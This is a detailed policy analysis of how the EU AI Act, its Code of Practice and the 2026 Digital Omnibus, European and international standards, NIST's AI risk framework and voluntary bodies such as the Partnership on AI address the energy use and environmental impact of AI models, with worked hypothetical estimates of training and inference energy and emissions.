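Risks to the environment appear in a separate list of examples, which signatories use when they look for further systemic risks. A signatory that considers its emissions and concludes that they are not a systemic risk has met the Code's requirement. The environmental risks most likely to be classed as systemic are those that arise from a model's capabilities, such as helping someone sabotage a chemical plant.

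### Are "fundamental rights" wide enough to include the environment?

Articles 9 and 55 both refer to fundamental rights. Ebert and colleagues argue that in this Act the phrase includes environmental protection, and that providers must therefore assess and reduce environmental risks.

Ebert and colleagues argue that the AI Act probably gives "fundamental rights" a wider meaning than usual, one that includes environmental protection. Article 1 of the Act presents environmental protection as one of the Charter's fundamental rights, although lawyers do not normally classify it as one. Article 37 of the Charter requires the EU to integrate a high level of environmental protection into its policies, but gives individuals no right to claim it. Ebert and colleagues doubt that the wording of Article 1 is a mistake, because the same phrase includes democracy and the rule of law, which appear in the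 Charter's preamble and have no article of their own. Nobody drafting EU law would mistake those for individual rights. If the drafters did intend a wider meaning, it should apply wherever the phrase occurs in the Act. The researchers add that without it, little would remain of the high level of protection that Article 1 promises.

Recital 48 of the Act gives this reading more support than the paper mentions. Under that recital, the "fundamental right to a high level of environmental protection" should be considered when judging how severe the harm from an AI system is. The Bundesnetzagentur, which supervises much of the Act in Germany, also describes environmental protection as one of the Charter's fundamental rights.

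Other parts of the Act suggest that its references to fundamental rights do not cover environmental harm, because they name the environment explicitly. The definition of a serious incident has one item for breaches of fundamental-rights law and another for harm to the environment, which would overlap if the first already included the second. Two articles name the environment as a reason to relax the rules. Article 46 lets authorities waive the normal approval procedure for a high-risk system in exceptional cases, including for environmental protection. Article 59 lets developers reuse personal data in supervised tests of AI that serves certain public interests, including the environment. The European Commission's *Frequently Asked Questions* also leaves the environment out of its summary of the Act's aims, which mentions fundamental rights, democracy and the rule of law.

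The Charter is not much help either. Under Article 52(5), courts can use principles such as Article 37 only to interpret the laws that implement them and to rule on whether those laws are valid. The AI Act may be such a law, so a judge could take Article 37 into account. But using it to impose a detailed duty on private companies that the legislators did not write down would go much further.

The right to private and family life provides another, undisputed basis for considering environmental harm. In *López Ostra v. Spain* (1994), the European Court of Human Rights held that severe pollution can violate this right. The Charter protects the same right, so a provider whose system could cause serious pollution near people's homes should consider that risk under Article 9, however Article 37 is interpreted. This reasoning applies to the sewage controller but barely applies to the recruitment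 system, whose one tonne of CO2 has no identifiable victim.

The Charter argument is reasonable for damage that a system causes, where recital 48 directly supports it, but it probably fails for the electricity a system uses. No court has had to decide this because Article 9 does not apply yet.

Even if Ebert and colleagues' interpretation were accepted, the results of the risk assessment would not be public. They acknowledge that the documentation must describe the provider's risk management system but need not include the assessment or its results. Annex IV separately requires the provider to list sources of risk to fundamental rights, so the documentation might at least name energy use, but it would still be confidential.

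### What Parliament proposed in 2023

The European Parliament wanted to write the environment into the duties themselves. The text it adopted on 14 June 2023, as its position for negotiations with the member states, mentioned the environment in many of the places where the final Act does not:

| Subject | Parliament's text | Final Act |
|---|---|---|
| Ethical principles | An article asking for best efforts, including on environmental well-being | Recital 27, non-binding |
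| Risk management for high-risk systems | Risks to health, safety, rights and the environment | Risks to health, safety and fundamental rights |
| Automatic logs of high-risk systems | Ability to record energy use and work out environmental impact | Nothing on energy |
| Documentation of high-risk systems | Energy used in development and expected in use | Computing resources |
| Rights impact assessment | Foreseeable harm to the environment | Harm to people and groups |
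| General-purpose models, then called foundation models | Energy logging, and a duty to reduce energy use and waste | Energy record |

This history counts against the Charter argument. Parliament's version of Article 9 listed the environment next to fundamental rights, and the negotiators removed the environment. Parliament's Article 1 also listed the two separately, whereas the final version puts environmental protection under fundamental rights. That change would fit Ebert and colleagues' reading if the negotiators included the environment in fundamental rights to avoid repeating it. The simpler explanation is that they kept environmental protection as an aim of the Act without making it a duty.

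The loss of energy logging mattered because logging would have covered inference, for which the final Act requires no clear energy figure from anyone. But logging would have been difficult in practice. A company that built a recruitment system on another company's model, for example, would have depended on the model's provider or the cloud company for the figures.

The duty to reduce energy use looks like the greatest loss because it would have put the largest models at level 4, though it might not be in force today even if Parliament's text had been adopted. That text suspended the duty until technical standards existed, and the energy standards are still missing, according to the Bundesnetzagentur.

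### A missed opportunity?

Critics see these omissions as a failure of the whole law. Staigvilas, in *The Missing Climate Dimension in the EU AI Act*, calls the Act "strikingly silent" on climate action. He relies on Article 11 of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union, which requires the EU to integrate environmental protection into all its policies, and on the EU's binding climate targets. He objects that the Act does not treat energy-intensive systems as high-risk, and that the checks before a system goes on sale do not cover energy, water or emissions. He also worries that other countries will copy the Act, including this gap. During the negotiations, AlgorithmWatch, a German campaign group he cites, demanded that climate risk help decide which systems count as high-risk, and that developers and users monitor, publish and reduce their emissions.

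The Act requires providers of general-purpose models to record the models' energy use, although only authorities can see the record. Staigvilas therefore overstates the gap when he writes that the Act imposes no duty of energy transparency on AI providers. His treaty argument is also less decisive than it sounds, because Article 11 of the treaty applies to EU policies taken together and does not require every law to regulate every environmental effect of its subject.

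One argument for leaving the environment to other laws is that carbon pricing can cover both data centres and cement works, so that the companies that can cut emissions most cheaply do so first. Another is that the AI Act does not regulate the data-centre operators and power companies that control the cooling and the fuel. The authorities that check high-risk systems for bias and safety also have no particular expertise in energy. Because the high-risk list is not based on electricity use, extra duties for the systems on it would cover many that use little power and miss some that use the most.

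These are good reasons to keep limits and prices out of the AI Act, but less convincing reasons to leave out reporting requirements. EU rules on data centres cannot show which model used the electricity or cover a training run in Texas, whereas the AI Act applies to any model that a developer sells in Europe. Ebert and colleagues want binding efficiency and renewable-energy targets for data centres, as well as wider reporting under the AI Act. These proposals complement each other because the targets deal with how cleanly and efficiently a data centre runs, while the reporting deals with how much computing a company decides to do.

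### What the Digital Omnibus changed

The EU amended the Act in July 2026 through the Digital Omnibus, a law meant to simplify the AI rules. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) left the wording on the environment as it was in Articles 1, 3(49) and 95, and it added no energy field to Annex IV. Its main effect was delay:

- The duties for systems in the listed sensitive uses now start on 2 December 2027, sixteen months later than planned.
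- The duties for AI in regulated products, such as medical devices, start on 2 August 2028, a year later than planned.

Systems already on the market by then are exempt from the duties unless their design changes significantly, although providers and users of systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030. For many older systems, no one will ever have to record the computing resources used. Small and medium-sized firms, and companies just above the EU's size limit for that category, may use a simplified form for the documentation.

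Some of the technical amendments could also affect the environment. If a product needs outside certification only because of risks other than health and safety, the AI inside it no longer counts as high-risk for that reason. The amendment gives radio interference as an example, but its wording seems to cover products certified purely on environmental grounds too. By August 2027 the Commission must also specify where some of the high-risk duties are unnecessary because other product laws protect health, safety or fundamental rights equally well. Unless fundamental rights include environmental protection, the Commission can lift a duty without considering the effect on the environment.

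The Omnibus removed the Commission's power to approve a code of practice and give it general validity across the EU, so the Code's "N/A" exemption for training energy cannot gain general validity. Signatories can still rely on the Code because the Commission has published an assessment that it is adequate.

The new recitals weaken the Charter argument a little further. They give examples of the risks that the high-risk requirements address: bias, unpredictable behaviour, poor accuracy, vulnerability to attack and lack of transparency. The list is not exhaustive, but it omits energy use and the environment, even though legislators had spent months rereading these provisions.

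## Can the EU tighten the AI Act's energy rules without a new law?

The European Commission could make the existing energy record much more useful without a new law. It can specify how providers measure energy, and it can probably add items to the record. But none of its powers under the Act would let it require providers to publish their figures or use less electricity.

### Changing the record by delegated act

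A delegated act is a binding rule that the Commission adopts under a power in an existing law. According to myctrl.tools' *Article 53.5*, Article 53(5) lets the Commission use delegated acts to set "measurement and calculation methodologies" for the general-purpose model documentation listed in Annex XI, in particular on computing resources and energy. The purpose is to make the documentation comparable and verifiable.

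A delegated act on energy could settle whether the energy figure includes cooling and failed training runs. It would bind every provider that has to keep the record, including those that never signed the Code of Practice. It could also end the Code's "N/A" exemption by prescribing how providers must estimate their energy use when they have no meter readings. That would be the most direct response to the European Ombudsman's call for action on energy data.

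The records would still be confidential, so the rule would stay at level 2 on the five-level scale. A measurement method also cannot add an impact that Annex XI leaves out, such as water use. Inference is the difficult case because the Commission can prescribe how to measure its energy use only if "energy consumption of the model" includes inference. If the Court of Justice decided that the phrase means training alone, a delegated act under Article 53(5) could not extend it to inference.

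Article 53(6) avoids this problem by letting the Commission amend Annexes XI and XII themselves "in light of evolving technological developments". The Commission could add inference energy to Annex XI, arguing that reasoning models and agents have made inference far more energy-intensive since the Act was drafted. Adding emissions or water would be harder to justify, because the power stations and cooling towers responsible for them are not new technology. Adding energy to Annex XII would give the figures to companies that build products on a model, so a bank, for example, could compare two language models before choosing one. The public still would not see the figures, because under the EU treaties a delegated act can change only the non-essential parts of a law, and overriding the confidentiality that Article 53 guarantees would almost certainly go beyond that.

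Delegated acts also need some political support. Under Article 97, the Commission must consult experts from the member states, and then either Parliament or the Council can block the act within three months, or six if they extend the period.

In November 2024 Kilian Gross, a head of unit at the AI Office, said the Commission could put a method in a delegated act once it had one (Kroet, *EU Commission aims to regulate environmental impact of AI through delegated act*). His colleague Irina Orssich said that during the negotiations on the Act it had been "hardly possible" to measure AI's energy use.

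### The high-risk list and the 2028 reviews

Article 7 lets the Commission add uses to the high-risk list, again by delegated act. A new use must fall within one of the list's eight existing areas and threaten health, safety or fundamental rights at least as much as the uses already listed. The criteria include how autonomously the system acts and how easily people can reverse its decisions, but not how much electricity it uses. The Commission therefore could not use power consumption as grounds for listing video generators. Listing them would do little about their energy use anyway, since the documentation for high-risk systems covers computing resources but not energy.

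Article 112 requires the Commission to review the Act. By 2 August 2028, and every four years after that, it must report on progress with standards for the energy-efficient development of general-purpose models and assess whether further measures, including binding ones, are needed. By the same date it must evaluate the voluntary codes of conduct, including their effect on environmental sustainability.

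The report on standards cannot bind anyone, although the Green Software Foundation's *Software Carbon Intensity for AI and EU AI Act Environmental Compliance* (2026) says it may include legally binding corrective measures. A duty to publish or reduce energy use would need a new law, proposed by the Commission and agreed by Parliament and the Council. The AI Act took more than three years to pass, and the Digital Omnibus about eight months. A law that waited for the 2028 report is therefore unlikely to apply before 2029, and might take several years longer. The Commission is free to propose one sooner.

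### The 2026 study and consultation

To find a method, the Commission ordered a study on measuring and promoting energy-efficient, low-emission AI. As part of the study, it ran a consultation from 7 April to 15 May 2026. According to Digital Watch's *Consultation opens on measuring AI energy consumption and emissions in the EU*, the consultation was aimed at companies of all sizes that develop or deploy general-purpose models or AI systems, and at their suppliers. Suppliers matter because cloud companies and chip makers hold much of the data that model providers say they lack. Participants had to register before answering an anonymous questionnaire.

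The questions covered development and training as well as inference. They asked whether companies could get the data needed to calculate energy use, and which performance indicators would suit AI. Jones (2026), in *AI energy consumption and data centre rating under spotlight*, lists the data in question:

- computing resources, such as the number of operations, their numerical precision and the power the chips draw
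- electricity use, measured either by software or by physical meters
- hardware details, including the chip models, the location of the computation and the data centre's overheads
- supporting information, such as assumptions and the energy supply

This is much more than the Code's form requires, and the location is the most important addition.

The AI Office promised to publish a summary of the answers to the industry questionnaire, but apparently had not done so by early December 2026. The answers may also be unreliable, because a company that would rather not report inference energy has an incentive to say that the data are hard to get. Outsiders would have little chance to check such claims from an anonymous, aggregated summary.

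### A label without a legal basis

The study is also meant to help design a possible energy and emissions label for AI, which would be separate from the label planned for data centres. The Commission has not decided what the AI label would show. It could let customers compare models, as appliance labels let them compare fridges.

The Commission lacks a legal basis under the AI Act for an energy-efficiency label, according to *AI model providers might face EU energy-efficiency labeling system*, from the regulatory news service MLex. The Act's text supports this, at least for a compulsory label, because Article 53(5) concerns methods for confidential documentation and does not let the Commission order a provider to show part of it to customers.

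A voluntary label would be easier, since the Commission could publish a design and invite companies to use it. For companies that used it, the label would work at level 3. But providers of inefficient models would have little reason to join, so customers would see good grades for some models and no grades for the rest. Arcep (2025), the French telecoms regulator, wants the EU to combine a common measurement framework with a transparency requirement for the largest providers. That would supply the missing grades, but the requirement would need new legislation.

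### European standards

Article 40(2) requires the Commission to ask the European standards bodies for documents on reporting and documentation that improve how AI systems use resources, for example by reducing the energy a high-risk system consumes over its lifetime. The request must also cover the energy-efficient development of general-purpose models.

A standard on saving energy would create no presumption of compliance, because the Act contains no duty to save energy. The standard could recommend reductions, which would put it at level 4, but any company could ignore it. A standard for measuring energy would have more effect, because a provider that followed it could rely on the presumption for its energy record.

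The Commission sent its main request for AI standards to two of these bodies, CEN and CENELEC, in May 2023. Critics object that this was a year before the Act was final. The request covered ten subjects, including risk management and cybersecurity. It did not cover energy, and could hardly have done so, because negotiators had not yet agreed on the energy provision. By November 2024 the AI Office was also asking the standards groups to look for a way to make energy documentation comparable, according to its legal officer Laura Jugel, who spoke at the event Kroet covered. The Commission has told a campaign group that there is "no official definition" of energy-efficient AI at EU level, according to AlgorithmWatch's *The EU's empty promises on sustainable border AI*. Without one, it is hard to say what a standard on energy-efficient development should require.

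CEN and CENELEC published a technical report on environmentally sustainable AI in 2025. According to iTeh's *Environmentally sustainable Artificial Intelligence*, it was meant to provide a framework for quantifying AI's impact. However, a technical report only gives information and cannot create a presumption of compliance. A draft European standard, prEN 18287, is more promising. It contains guidelines and metrics for AI's environmental impact, and CEN and CENELEC planned to finish it in 2026. The Commission would still have to cite it in the Official Journal before it could create that presumption.

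Outsiders find this work hard to follow. In November 2026 the Ombudswoman closed a separate inquiry into how the Commission oversees AI standards. She found no maladministration, according to the case record published with a reply from the European Commission (2026). But she asked for more openness, as the title of the European Ombudsman's *Commission asked to enhance transparency around development of EU standards for AI* (2026) indicates. Openness matters for energy because a technical choice about what to count can more than double a company's figure.

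### International standards

The International Organization for Standardization (ISO), the International Telecommunication Union (ITU, a UN agency) and the international engineers' association IEEE are working on the same problem. Their experts agreed on a common agenda in work led by the French environment ministry. The updated version, from February 2026, is the Coalition for Sustainable AI's *Standardization for AI Environmental Sustainability* (2026). The agenda, which is not itself a standard, is meant to stop the three bodies from producing contradictory methods.

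The bodies' documents still differ in scope, as the G7 French Presidency's *Overview of voluntary industry-led, academic, or multistakeholder initiatives* (2026) shows:

| Document | Status in early 2026 | Stages | Impacts |
|---|---|---|---|
| ISO/IEC TR 20226 | Published technical report | Inference | Overview, including carbon, pollution and waste |
| ITU-T L.1801, also issued by the European body ETSI | Published standard | Training and inference | Energy and raw materials over the full life cycle |
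| IEEE P7100 | Draft, planned for 2026 | Training and inference | Energy, water, carbon, materials and electronic waste, computing efficiency |

The Commission could build on the ITU standard. But a life-cycle assessment needs data on chip manufacture that few companies publish. The Coalition for Sustainable AI therefore suggests that assessments could begin with greenhouse gases alone, because energy data are easier to get, and add water and materials later. It also warns that companies may not use a published standard, because of its cost, industry reluctance or a lack of enforcement.

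### What a comparable method must settle

Any common method has to define what counts as part of the model. The Coalition for Sustainable AI wants companies to report training, inference, and data collection and storage. It admits that failed and unfinished training runs are hard to attribute to a particular system. These runs may still use too much energy to ignore, since counting experiments at Facebook's ratio would add 50% to the hypothetical run's energy.

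Adapted models raise a similar problem. The coalition wants an assessment to consider a model's "genealogy", meaning the earlier models that went into it. If ten companies fine-tune the same model and each reports the original training run in full, the total counts that run ten times. The Code of Practice avoids this double counting but spreads the total across several files. A method could have each company report the original run and its own modification on separate lines.

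The result also depends on the unit. An annual total suits a company's accounts, while energy per token or per image helps customers choose between models. Some units can hide waste. For example, the Green Software Foundation lets developers report training emissions per arithmetic operation or per parameter. A developer that doubled its training time for no benefit would double its emissions but report the same emissions per operation.

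Models often share hardware, both at the same moment and over the years. The foundation's method, which extends a published ISO standard, divides the emissions from making the hardware like this:

model's share = hardware emissions × (time reserved ÷ expected lifetime) × (resources reserved ÷ total resources)

If two of a server's eight accelerators are reserved for a model for half the server's life, the model accounts for an eighth of the server's embodied emissions. For the hypothetical training run, suppose that making each of the 20,000 accelerators, with its part of the server, caused 300 kilograms of emissions (an invented figure), or 6,000 tonnes in total. A 90-day run would account for about 300 tonnes if the hardware is used for five years, and about 490 if it is used for three. The difference comes entirely from a guess about when the owner will replace the chips.

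The formula also leaves some emissions unassigned to any model, such as a quarter of the emissions from making an accelerator that is unreserved for a quarter of its life. The Coalition for Sustainable AI says that assessments must account for shared infrastructure even when precise attribution is difficult, and must document the assumptions. A regulator would have to prescribe the assumptions, or each company could choose the ones that make its emissions look lowest.

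A method for calculating emissions must also specify whether to use location-based or market-based accounting, and whether to use the grid's average or marginal carbon intensity. The average is the grid's total emissions divided by its total electricity. The marginal figure covers only the power stations that produce more when demand rises. The two can differ widely on a mostly clean grid. If the hypothetical run took place on the grid with an average of 50 g/kWh, but gas plants emitting 400 g/kWh met the extra demand, its emissions would be about 3,000 tonnes using the average and 23,800 tonnes using the marginal figure.

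The coalition requires assessments to consider national fuel mixes and connections between grids, but this does not settle either choice. The Green Software Foundation uses the local grid and excludes offsets, but acknowledges that experts dispute whether to use average or marginal figures. It also concedes that there is a reasonable case for reporting only energy, because kilowatt-hours are easier to verify and regulators would not have to approve a carbon database.

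That case is strong for the AI Act because Annex XI covers energy use, not emissions. The Commission could require providers to state how much electricity they used, where and when, without settling the carbon dispute. Authorities could then calculate emissions using whichever grid figure suited their purpose, and recalculate if they later chose a different one.

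## What does NIST's AI risk guidance say about environmental impact?

The best-known American guidance on AI risk comes from NIST, an agency of the US Department of Commerce that develops measurement methods and standards but cannot regulate AI companies. The guidance lists more of AI's environmental impacts than the EU's compulsory energy record does, including water use, emissions and electronic waste. But it is voluntary, so a company can choose which impacts to measure, keep the results to itself and decide not to act on them.

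NIST has published three main documents on AI risk. The AI Risk Management Framework dates from January 2023. An online companion, the Playbook, suggests ways to carry it out, and a Profile from July 2024 applies it to generative AI, which produces text, images and other content.

### The four functions

NIST's *Artificial Intelligence Risk Management Framework (AI RMF 1.0)* (2023) is meant for any organisation that designs, develops, deploys or uses AI. Congress ordered work on it in a 2020 law, and more than 240 organisations contributed over 18 months, according to the overview page, NIST's *AI Risk Management Framework*. It divides the work into four functions:

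- Govern: the organisation sets policies, assigns responsibilities and decides how much risk it will accept.
- Map: it describes the system, its purpose and whom or what it could affect, and makes a first decision on whether to go ahead.
- Measure: it tests the system and tracks the risks found under Map.
- Manage: it ranks those risks and responds by reducing, transferring, avoiding or accepting them.

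The functions contain 72 subcategories, NIST's term for short statements of what an organisation should achieve. Only one, MEASURE 2.12, is specifically about the environment. Under it, organisations should assess and document the "environmental impact and sustainability of AI model training and management activities", but it gives no unit, method or target.

### The environment in version 1.0

The environment also comes up in several other places:

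| Part of the framework | What it says about the environment |
|---|---|
| Executive summary | AI can harm the environment and the planet; sustainability is a core concept of responsible AI |
| Framing of risk | The environment and the planet can suffer harm; heavy computing has energy and environmental implications |
| Audience | Environmental groups can advise on impacts and on where to set boundaries for AI |
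| Definition of "safe" | AI systems should not endanger the environment |
| MAP 1.1 | Organisations should understand and document possible effects on the planet |
| MEASURE 2.12 | Organisations should assess and document environmental impact |
| Appendix B | The environmental impact of computing is a new or greater risk than in traditional software |

Most of these passages are at level 1 on the five-level scale because they mention environmental impact without recommending any action. MEASURE 2.12 also recommends a record, but it falls short of level 2 because the record is for the organisation's own use and no authority is entitled to see it.

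NIST's framework classifies energy use inconsistently. The section on framing risk lists it among the risks that AI shares with other software, which a company could take as a reason to leave it out of its AI risk management. Appendix B lists it among the risks that AI creates or increases. Appendix B is the better guide for a large model, because training one can require 20,000 accelerators for three months, and few ordinary programs need that much computing.

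There is also a gap between Map and Measure. MEASURE 2.12 covers environmental impact "as identified in the MAP function". MAP 1.1 mentions the planet, but the heading of MAP 5, which covers the likelihood and size of each impact, refers only to individuals, groups, communities, organisations and society. A team that took that heading literally could reach the Measure stage without having identified any environmental impacts.

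### Trustworthy AI can waste electricity

The framework's main concept is trustworthiness, and environmental sustainability is not one of its seven characteristics. A trustworthy system works accurately and consistently, is safe, withstands attacks and failures, protects privacy and keeps harmful bias under control. Its makers are accountable and open about it, and people can understand how it works and what its output means.

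NIST's definition of "safe" covers some environmental damage, so an AI sewage-works controller that polluted a river would not meet it. But a chatbot that used twice as much electricity as necessary could still have all seven of NIST's characteristics of trustworthy AI.

NIST's choice is defensible, since trustworthiness is about whether people can rely on a system, and an inefficient system may still be reliable. But the seven characteristics matter elsewhere in the framework. Under GOVERN 1.2, organisations should build them into their policies, and MEASURE 2.12 itself belongs to a category about evaluating systems "for trustworthy characteristics". A company that organises its work around the seven can easily overlook energy. *Framing the Risk Management Framework*, by the US campaign group Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC), mentions environmental impact as a concern of the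 Measure function, but its list of what companies should regularly test runs from validity to fairness and leaves energy out.

### What the Playbook suggests

The Playbook is much more specific. Its chapter on *Measure*, the third function, divides environmental impacts into three groups. Direct impacts come from energy use, water use and greenhouse gas emissions. Indirect impacts include rebound effects, where greater efficiency leads people to use more of something and so cancels out the savings. The third group covers impacts from mining raw materials and from making, transporting and disposing of equipment.

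The chapter suggests six actions for MEASURE 2.12:

- Put environmental indicators into design and development plans, including reduced consumption.
- Choose indicators for energy, water or emissions, and use them.
- Set measurable baselines for sustainable operation.
- Weigh the system's performance against its sustainability.
- Decide what levels of consumption and emissions are acceptable, and what to do if the system exceeds them.
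- Estimate emissions over the system's whole life, for example with an online carbon calculator.

It also lists questions to answer in the documentation, such as whether the organisation tracks its emissions and whether a deployed system could cause a toxic spill or an explosion.

Together, the suggestions reach level 4 because they include reducing consumption. They fall short of level 5 because each organisation sets its own limit. For example, a company whose model used 10,000 MWh a year could set its limit at 15,000 MWh.

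The Playbook also clarifies MEASURE 2.12, which refers to "training and management activities" and does not mention inference. The Playbook's explanation covers computing for "training and operation", so NIST evidently meant to include the electricity a model uses once it is on sale. Companies in the EU have no similar guidance on the disputed wording of their energy record.

NIST describes its suggestions as voluntary and invites organisations to use "as many – or as few" as apply to them.

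### The Generative AI Profile

NIST's *Artificial Intelligence Risk Management Framework: Generative Artificial Intelligence Profile* (2024) lists twelve risks that generative AI creates or makes worse. Environmental impacts are fifth on the list, which also includes easier access to information about weapons and the production of false content. The Profile defines environmental impacts as the effects of the heavy computing used to train or operate models, and related outcomes that may harm ecosystems.

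The Profile states that training one language model can release as much carbon as 300 return flights between New York and San Francisco. The comparison goes back to a 2019 paper by Emma Strubell and colleagues, *Energy and Policy Considerations for Deep Learning in NLP*, but the Profile misdescribes it. The paper's figure of about 284 tonnes, roughly 315 times one passenger's share of the return flight, was for an automated search that tried thousands of model designs. Training the model once emitted less than a tenth of a tonne. Still, 284 tonnes is too low as a guide to today's largest models. The hypothetical training run would emit roughly 10 times as much on the cleaner grid and 80 times as much on the dirtier one.

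The Profile's other claims are more reliable. It cites research showing that generative tasks, such as summarising a text, take more energy than sorting texts into categories. It also warns that there is no agreed method for estimating generative AI's environmental impacts. Standards bodies have since published methods, but companies can still choose among several. The Federation of American Scientists wants Congress to direct NIST and the Department of Energy to produce uniform metrics, which MEASURE 2.12 lacks.

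The Profile suggests four actions under MEASURE 2.12:

- Assess safety to physical environments when deploying a system.
- Document expected environmental impacts in decisions about product design.
- Measure or estimate impacts such as energy and water use for training, fine-tuning and deployment, and check the trade-off between resources used in training and in inference.
- Check whether carbon capture or offset programmes work, and address concerns about greenwashing.

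Under the last of these, a company that reports low emissions because it has bought offsets should check that the offsets represent real reductions. Neither the AI Act nor the EU's Code of Practice calls for this check.

Still, the environment is a minor subject in the Profile. Of more than 200 suggested actions, only four carry the environmental label: the last three in the list above and one about identifying the people and ecosystems that a system might affect. All four come under Measure and none under Govern or Manage, so the Profile advises companies to find out how much electricity a model uses but offers no specific advice on what to do with the answer. This is probably because the public working group behind the Profile concentrated on governance, tracing the origin of content, testing before release, and disclosing incidents.

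### What a company would write down

Suppose the developer of the hypothetical training run releases its model as a chatbot in the United States and decides to follow MEASURE 2.12. The run took place on the dirtier grid. Suppose also that the data centre evaporated one litre of water per kilowatt-hour of computing energy, and that people send the chatbot 100 million prompts a day at Google's 0.24 watt-hours each. The rate of water use and the number of prompts are invented. The developer could produce either of these records:

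| Subject | Detailed record | Brief record |
|---|---|---|
| Electricity for training | 59,600 MWh, including overheads | "Substantial" |
| Emissions from training | 23,800 tonnes, based on the local grid | "Our cloud supplier buys clean power" |
| Water for cooling | 52 million litres | Not measured |
| Making the hardware | About 300 tonnes for the run's share | Not considered |
| Electricity for inference | 8,760 MWh a year | Not measured |
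| Acceptable level | 0.30 watt-hours per median prompt | None set |
| Response | Train a smaller version | Impact accepted |

The Profile asks companies to check the trade-off between energy used for training and energy used for inference. Suppose that training a smaller model to imitate the large one takes another 2,000 MWh and cuts inference energy by a quarter, or 2,190 MWh a year. The savings would offset the extra training energy in about eleven months. If the developer expects to replace the model after six months, the smaller version would increase total electricity use. A developer that recorded only training energy could not work this out.

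Even the detailed record's acceptable level doesn't limit total energy use. If the number of prompts doubled, inference would use 17,520 MWh a year, and the developer would still be below its limit of 0.30 watt-hours per prompt.

The brief record is nearly useless, yet the developer could plausibly say that it follows the framework. NIST allows qualitative as well as quantitative assessment, so "substantial" may count as a finding. Under MEASURE 1.1, organisations should start with their most significant risks and document those that they will not or cannot measure, which covers the blanks on water and inference. The Manage function allows organisations to accept a risk. The developer could even skip MEASURE 2.12, because organisations may select among the subcategories. It could not then truthfully say that it had followed that subcategory, but it could still say that it used the framework.

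No one checks these records. NIST doesn't collect them or certify the organisations that keep them, and the framework doesn't require organisations to publish them, so an outsider could not tell which of the two records the developer had written.

This flexibility makes sense for many of the risks in the framework, but less so for emissions. A hospital and a games studio need different standards of accuracy, so NIST could not sensibly set one for both. The framework defines risk as a combination of how likely an event is and how bad it would be, but emissions from electricity are certain whenever the local grid burns fossil fuels. It defines risk tolerance as an organisation's readiness to bear a risk in pursuit of its objectives. A company bears part of the harm from a faulty product through lost customers and lawsuits, but nearly all of the harm from 23,800 tonnes of carbon dioxide falls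 on other people, so the company's own tolerance is a poor guide to whether that harm is acceptable.

### The instruction to remove "climate change"

In its AI Action Plan, published on 23 July 2025, the White House told NIST to revise the framework. According to a notice above the online version of NIST's *Executive Summary* (2023), the revision is to remove references to misinformation, to diversity, equity and inclusion, and to climate change.

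Neither Version 1.0 nor the Generative AI Profile contains the phrase "climate change". It appears once in the Playbook's entry on MEASURE 2.12, where the reading list includes a 2021 Association for Computing Machinery briefing titled *Computing and Climate Change*. Deleting the phrase would therefore remove nothing from the framework's environmental passages. Deleting references to diversity, equity and inclusion would change the framework, because all of GOVERN 3 is about them.

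A wider reading could weaken the guidance much more. NIST might treat every mention of greenhouse gases as a reference to climate change. The Playbook would then lose its advice on estimating emissions, and the Profile its advice on offsets, but both could still cover energy and water. That loss would be tolerable for anyone who knew where the computing took place, because they could work out the emissions from the electricity used. On the widest reading, NIST would delete MEASURE 2.12 and the passages on sustainability and the planet, and the framework would no longer recommend examining electricity use.

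The White House presumably did not mean to order the removal of a phrase that was not there, so one of the wider readings seems more likely. However, officials who wanted to keep MEASURE 2.12 could argue that energy and water use affect costs and local supplies, regardless of one's views on the climate.

In August 2026, more than a year after the instruction, NIST still described the revised version as "in progress". NIST says the Playbook will follow once the framework is finished. Until the revision appears, version 1.0 remains the text to use, including MEASURE 2.12. NIST has continued to build on that version, releasing a concept note in April 2026 for a new profile on AI in critical infrastructure, according to its main page on the framework, *AI Risk Management Framework*. The profile is meant to point infrastructure operators to specific risk management practices.

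If NIST removed the environmental passages, companies could still measure their energy use and follow the old version of the framework. The revision would matter most where a contract or law refers to the latest version.

### When voluntary guidance gains legal weight

A contract is the simplest way to make the guidance binding. If a city buys a chatbot and the contract requires the documentation described in MEASURE 2.12, a supplier that fails to provide it is in breach. The contract should also specify the information the city wants, such as energy per prompt and the location of the servers, because if it only cites the framework, the supplier could comply with a brief record.

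Data & Society (2026), a US research institute, published a handbook with the GovAI Coalition, a network of public agencies, on including environmental criteria in public purchases of AI. The handbook draws on ten months of fieldwork and five months of interviews and focus groups with local government staff and specialists in greener software. It recommends simple steps that staff can add to an ordinary purchase, which a small city with no energy expert could realistically take. The Profile's own suggestions on suppliers and contracts cover matters such as intellectual property, privacy and security, but do not mention energy.

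State laws can also reward companies for following the guidance. The clearest example in force is the Texas Responsible Artificial Intelligence Governance Act, which took effect on 1 January 2026. It gives a company a defence if it discovers its own violation through an internal review while substantially complying with the most recent version of the Generative AI Profile or another recognised framework. The law prohibits conduct such as unlawful discrimination and encouraging self-harm, but none of its prohibitions concerns energy or emissions, so a company would need the defence only for other violations. The Profile makes more than 200 suggestions and only four are environmental, so a court would be unlikely to find that a company had not "substantially" complied because it ignored those four. If NIST deleted any environmental advice from the Profile, that advice would also drop out of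 the Texas test, because the law refers to the most recent version.

As first passed, Colorado's 2024 AI Act on discrimination by automated decisions offered a similar defence to companies that followed the framework. Legislators then postponed its start from February 2026, so Texas is the stronger example. Montana's Right to Compute Act of 2025 requires operators of critical infrastructure controlled by AI to write a risk management policy that considers the framework or a comparable standard, so a power company could consider MEASURE 2.12 and decide that it did not apply.

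US consumer-protection law forbids deceptive claims, so a developer would also take a legal risk if it advertised its compliance with MEASURE 2.12 but had no environmental record. Even a brief record would greatly reduce that risk, because the framework calls for so little that a claim to have followed it is hard to prove false.

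## What can the Partnership on AI and other voluntary initiatives enforce?

The Partnership on AI, a voluntary body, cannot make a company measure, publish or reduce its energy use. Some other initiatives use auditors or standard tests, but they can at most withdraw a company's membership or label. Stronger sanctions come from regulators, customers or investors who act when a company's public promise turns out to be misleading.

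### What joining the Partnership involves

Amazon, Facebook, Google, IBM and Microsoft founded the Partnership on AI in 2016, according to its *Progress Through Partnership*, and Apple joined soon afterwards. It is a US nonprofit that brings companies together with universities, media organisations and campaign groups. In July 2026 the Partnership said it had more than 150 partners. Its *Annual report 2025* (2026) lists Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI among its partners, but not Anthropic, Mistral or the chip maker Nvidia.

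Companies provided 53% of the Partnership's revenue in 2025, and philanthropy provided the rest. According to Partnership on AI's *Transparency and Governance*, companies and nonprofits hold equal numbers of board seats, the main corporate donations are not tied to particular projects, and directors do not decide what the research concludes. These rules limit companies' influence over the Partnership but give it no power over its corporate members.

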